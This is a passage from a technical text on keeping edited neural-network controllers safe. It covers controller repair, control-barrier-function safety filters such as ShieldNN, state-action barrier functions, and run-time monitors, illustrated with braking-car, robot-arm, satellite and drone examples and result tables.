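Car2D is a four-state car that steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the forward analysis found a possible violation at the third time step. ReachECO repaired and certified the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 of 40,000 cells, searching up to three steps deep. The sampled trajectories almost never visited some of those cells. The changes there may prevent rare collisions that 1,000 runs would miss, or may only compensate for boxes larger than the true reachable set. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, but the certificate is valid in both cases.

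All three systems have four state variables or fewer, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main open problem. The docking grid already has about 690 million cells. The method can handle this many because it examines only the cells that trajectories can reach, but with as many thresholds per variable, the grid for a six-state drone would have 18 trillion cells. The box computations are also specific to each benchmark, so a new system needs its own.

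The restriction to controllers with constant commands in each cell matters more to an engineer who already has a ReLU network. She could evaluate the network once per cell and store the results in a lookup table. But replacing the network with the table is an edit, and the rounding it introduces may use up the original network's slack. ReachECO would then have to certify the table from scratch.

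## Filters and monitors at run time

Each method so far requires a new proof or a new repair after every edit. An engineer can instead place a fixed safety filter between the network and the machine. The filter checks each command and replaces any that fail the CBF condition. The safety proof is about the filter, so it stays valid when the network changes.

### The nearest admissible command

The quadratic program that combined a CLF with a CBF becomes a filter if the engineer drops the Lyapunov constraint and minimises the distance to the network's command k(x):

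minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over the permitted inputs u, subject to

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

With one constraint and no input limits, the program has a closed-form solution. Let s(x) be the slack of the network's command. If s is at least zero, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If s is negative, the shortest correction points along L_g h, because components at right angles to it have no effect on h'. Adding c L_g hᵀ to the command raises the slack to s + c‖L_g h‖², which reaches zero at c = −s/‖L_g h‖². The filtered command is therefore

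u = k(x) + max(0, −s(x)) L_g h(x)ᵀ / ‖L_g h(x)‖².

Correcting the input does not change the derivative of h where L_g h is zero, as it is when the car is at rest. If h is a CBF, the barrier condition already holds at those states, so no correction is needed.

If an edited network commands braking at 3.5 m/s² on the boundary of C, at 50 m and 20 m/s, the slack is −2.5 m/s. Since L_g h is 5, the filter raises the command to 3.5 + 2.5 × 5/25 = 4 m/s². It would leave a command of 4.5 m/s² unchanged.

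With a single input, the formula's result always stays within the brake limit if h is a CBF and the network's command is within the limit. With several inputs, the formula can return a command the actuators cannot deliver, so a solver has to handle the limits and the barrier constraint together.

In the passenger example from the first section, the filter would have raised the edited controller's braking command to 4 m/s² on the boundary and left its gentler braking at 200 m unchanged.

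### What the guarantee still rests on

Whatever the network returns, the command that reaches the brakes is admissible, so C stays invariant by the CBF theorem. This holds after fine-tuning, after a patch, and even if someone replaces the network with a random number generator. (In a digital controller, a filter with the sampled-data margin also covers abrupt patches.)

The function h must still be a valid CBF for the real machine, and worn brakes can make it invalid. Test runs with the old network may not reveal such a fault, because a new network can take the machine to states the old one never visited.

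The program must also have a solution at every state. A single CBF ensures this, but several constraints can conflict, as they did when a truck followed the car. The engineer has to decide in advance what the filter does when no solution exists. If it relaxes the barrier constraint, the proof no longer applies.

The filter also needs a correct state estimate. If the car is on the boundary at 20 m/s but its sensor reads 19.5 m/s, the filter computes h = 2.5 m and accepts any braking above 3.75 m/s². Like an offline test, it therefore has to allow for the worst-case measurement error. However, its slack does not have to cover the network's sensitivity to such errors, because the filter checks the command that the network actually issued.

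The computation has to finish before the next update, because h can keep falling until a corrected command arrives.

Finally, the edit must not change the filter. This is easy to get wrong when the filter is itself a network, because training the whole chain end to end would adjust the filter's weights too. The same problem is harder to notice with a shared perception module. If fine-tuning changes how that module estimates the gap, the filter receives different estimates even though its own code is unchanged.

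### ShieldNN

ShieldNN, which Ferlez and colleagues designed in 2020 for a vehicle near a disc-shaped obstacle, is an early example of a filter built as a neural network. Their barrier function requires the vehicle to keep a greater distance the more directly it faces the obstacle. With their settings, the minimum distance is 4 m when the vehicle points away from the obstacle and 7.7 m when it points straight at it.

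At each orientation ξ, the admissible steering commands form an interval from l(ξ) to −l(−ξ). A verification program checks this for the chosen vehicle and barrier function, and also checks that the curve l is concave. A ReLU network N₀ then approximates l by tangent lines. Because a concave function lies below its tangents, the approximation errs on the safe side. The filter clips the steering command β to the resulting interval:

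min(max(N₀(ξ), β), −N₀(−ξ)).

A ReLU network can compute maxima and minima exactly, so this filter needs no training.

Ferlez and colleagues tested one filter with three driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The table gives the share of 200 test runs in which the car hit an obstacle.

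| How the agent was trained | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| no obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% |

They attribute the remaining 0.5 per cent, a single run, to differences between the vehicle model and the simulated car. They also fine-tuned the second and third agents for 500 episodes on a new track, the kind of edit an engineer would make. With ShieldNN in place, neither agent hit an obstacle there.

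In the last row, when the filter was removed, the agent trained with it hit obstacles about five times as often as the agent trained without one. The filter had prevented nearly all collisions during training, so the agent trained with it had little chance to learn to avoid them. An engineer who fine-tunes a network behind a filter therefore needs new evidence of safety before removing the filter.

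The filter also protects only against what its barrier function describes. By the end of training, the agent with the filter hit the curb in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the agent that faced obstacles without a filter. The filter steered the car away from obstacles, but its barrier function did not include the edge of the road.

### State-action barrier functions

In discrete time, the filter must choose u so that B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0, where f gives the next state and B ≤ 0 marks the certified set. If B is a neural network or f is nonlinear, this constraint is usually non-convex, so a solver may be slow or return a poor answer.

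He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by learning a function Q(x, u) that approximates B(f(x, u)) directly. They give it the form

Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u + uᵀQ₃(x)u,

where neural networks compute q₁, q₂ and Q₃ from the state, and Q₃ is positive semidefinite. At any given state, Q is then a convex quadratic in u, so finding the nearest command with Q ≤ 0 is a small convex problem. For a single input, it amounts to clipping the command to an interval. The filter also no longer needs the model f while the machine runs.

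The learned Q differs from B(f(x, u)) by some error, which they assume is at most Δ. To allow for it, they choose B so that, from every certified state, some permitted input makes B(f(x, u)) ≤ −λ. The filter then requires Q(x, u) ≤ −λ + Δ. The input that achieves −λ satisfies this requirement, so the program always has a solution. Any input that satisfies it gives

B(f(x, u)) ≤ −λ + 2Δ,

which is at most zero if Δ ≤ λ/2. The next state is then certified as well, and the argument repeats. If the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by up to κ, it is enough that λ ≥ 2Δ + L_B κ, where L_B is the Lipschitz constant of B.

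This margin requires that the machine can always move further into its certified set. The braking car has no reverse gear, so from the certified state with the smallest gap, no command leads to a state strictly inside the set.

*State-action control barrier functions* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives results for a simulated pendulum between elastic walls. The controller is a network trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead at every update. The test used 551 starting states close to the edge of the certified set.

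| Filter | Safe runs | Time per step | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.5% | 0.02 ms | 99.7 |
| learned B | 63.5% | 2.3 ms | 126.2 |
| quadratic Q, no margin | 70.1% | 1.0 ms | 131.8 |
| quadratic Q, with margin λ | 100% | 0.9 ms | 98.8 |

The filter in the second row, whose barrier function may be wrong, raised the cost by more than a quarter without increasing the number of safe runs. Adding the margin made far more difference than making the filter faster. The pendulum's controller updates every 50 ms, so even the slowest filter was fast enough, but a machine that updates every millisecond would need the faster one.

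He and colleagues measured the 100 per cent safety rate in simulated runs. To prove safety, they would need Δ ≤ 0.025 at every relevant state and input, because they set λ to 0.05. The quadratic form makes a small Δ harder to achieve because it can't represent every dependence on u. A general neural network for Q could represent them, but with the same margin it kept only 96.9 per cent of runs safe, mainly because the solver returned suboptimal commands.

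### When the filter intervenes often

A filter that keeps the machine safe can still prevent it from completing its task, as in the trap behind the round obstacle. This can also happen with policies that imitate demonstrations, because a correction can push the machine into states that the training data didn't cover.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of robot movements by gradually refining random noise. They added a moving object to three simulated robot-arm tasks. The policy completed 91 per cent of the runs without a safety mechanism and 4 per cent with a CBF filter.

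The paper's own filter keeps the arm on its intended path and changes only its speed. Before each small advance, it computes which regions the arm and the moving object could occupy and checks that the arm could still stop in time. If the check fails, the arm performs the last stopping motion that passed. Under the same safety rule as the CBF filter, this filter raised the success rate to 69 per cent. The 68-point improvement in the abstract compares the CBF filter with a version that also permits gentle contact. On a real arm working close to people, success was 37 percentage points higher than with a reactive filter.

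The proof covers any policy that supplies the path, so it still holds after the policy is edited. It assumes known limits on measurement errors and on how fast people and objects move. It also assumes that the arm is safe once it stands still, which isn't true of a drone in flight.

Another way to reduce interventions is to train the network with the filter in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy uses the same filter in training and operation, and learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. The filter searches for a nearby action that a learned safety function rates as safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned function. An agent trained with ShieldNN also collected 28 per cent more reward during training than one that faced the same obstacles without it.

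*CBF-RL* (2025) removes the filter after training. Without it, a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world. Removing the filter saves computation, but safety then depends on the network's weights again, so the next edit can make the controller unsafe.

Learned filters can also run fast enough on real machines. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a learned CBF filter ran 200 times a second on a ground robot's onboard computer. The same type of filter kept a small quadcopter away from obstacles, although there it corrected a conventional linear controller. Of these hardware tests, the robot arm test provides the most direct evidence about filtering a learned policy.

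### Checking the certificate a few seconds ahead

A monitor observes the machine and raises an alarm, but it doesn't change the command. Preventing an accident requires a backup that acts on the alarm in time. If the car is on the boundary of C at 20 m/s when its monitor raises an alarm, it has 50 m left and needs 40 m to stop under full braking. The backup therefore has half a second to take over.

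Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, designed a monitor for barrier functions that are too large to verify over the whole state space. At each observation, the monitor computes a set containing every state the machine could reach within a fixed time under any permitted input. If that set contains no unsafe state, the monitor does no further checks. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero. It then checks the barrier conditions in the linear region of the ReLU barrier function around that point, and in the neighbouring linear regions. If a check fails, the monitor triggers the backup.

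The monitor proves safety over a finite horizon, provided it runs fast enough. Suppose observations arrive every ε seconds and the backup needs H seconds. If the monitor checks 2ε + H seconds ahead and always finishes within ε seconds, a positive result guarantees safety for at least the next H seconds. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 s, its monitor would have to check 4.2 seconds ahead.

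The barrier condition in the paper includes the controller's command, but the monitor has access only to the limits on that command. To protect an arbitrary edited network, the condition would have to hold for every command within those limits.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables. An offline verifier did not finish within two hours on a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, while the controller updated every 100 ms. The theorem requires every check to finish on time, and an average doesn't establish that.

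Looking further ahead produced many more alarms. For that network, the monitor stopped 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 164 at 20 seconds. An alarm means only that a condition fails somewhere in the predicted region, so the satellite may not have been in danger. But near the boundary, an alarm may come too late for the backup to prevent a violation.

### A statistical alarm

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study systems with random disturbances and unknown dynamics. Their barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. An edit to the controller can make B rise on average, and the monitor tests for this while the system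 runs.

It keeps a score M, which starts at 1. At every step it multiplies M by

1 + λδ,

where δ is the latest change in B. The monitor chooses λ before it observes δ, using earlier changes, and keeps it between 0 and 1/B so that M can't become negative. With λ = 4, a rise of 0.05 in B multiplies M by 1.2. If B doesn't rise on average, neither does M. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that M ever reaches 1/α by α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and at most 5 per cent of runs with a valid certificate produce a false alarm.

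This probability concerns false alarms, and the method gives no corresponding bound on missed failures. The cap on λ makes some misses unavoidable. If B rises steadily, M can't grow by a larger factor than B. A run that starts at B = 0.2 and leaves the safe set at B = 1 therefore produces a score of at most 5, so the monitor raises no alarm. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. To keep the total risk of a false alarm over 100 runs at 5 per cent, an engineer would have to set α to 0.0005, which raises the threshold to 2,000.

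The monitor was tested on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The faults included rotating the commands by 90 degrees and pushing the hand with a constant force. The threshold was lowered at the start of each run for earlier alarms, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10 to 27 per cent. No fault-free run triggered an alarm.

Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, this fell to 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the score had grown enough to trigger the alarm. Stopping the arm didn't improve the task success rate, which stayed around 6 per cent. When the policy's outputs were corrected using the collected runs, the robot completed 56 per cent of its tasks and left the workspace only once.

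### Retraining on the alarms

Yu and colleagues also use alarms to improve the controller when the system's dynamics are unknown. One of their monitors estimates the rate of change of the barrier function from successive observations and flags states that violate a barrier condition. Another estimates how soon a violation could occur. They then train the controller and the barrier function on the flagged states.

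They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table gives the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe set, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training data | States flagged | Time spent safely |
|---|---|---|
| original controller | – | 93.99% |
| unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% |
| unsafe states and barrier violations | 548 | 99.13% |

Monitoring the barrier conditions produced a better controller from fewer flagged states than monitoring for unsafe states did. This is probably because a barrier violation can appear while the drone still has time to turn away, whereas an unsafe state is detected only after the mistake has happened.

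A safety rate of 99.13 per cent still means about one second of unsafe flight in every two minutes. The estimated barrier condition also failed about 9 per cent of the time after the repair. Yu and colleagues state that the repaired controllers come with no guarantee, so the method provides alarms and better training data, but not a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.
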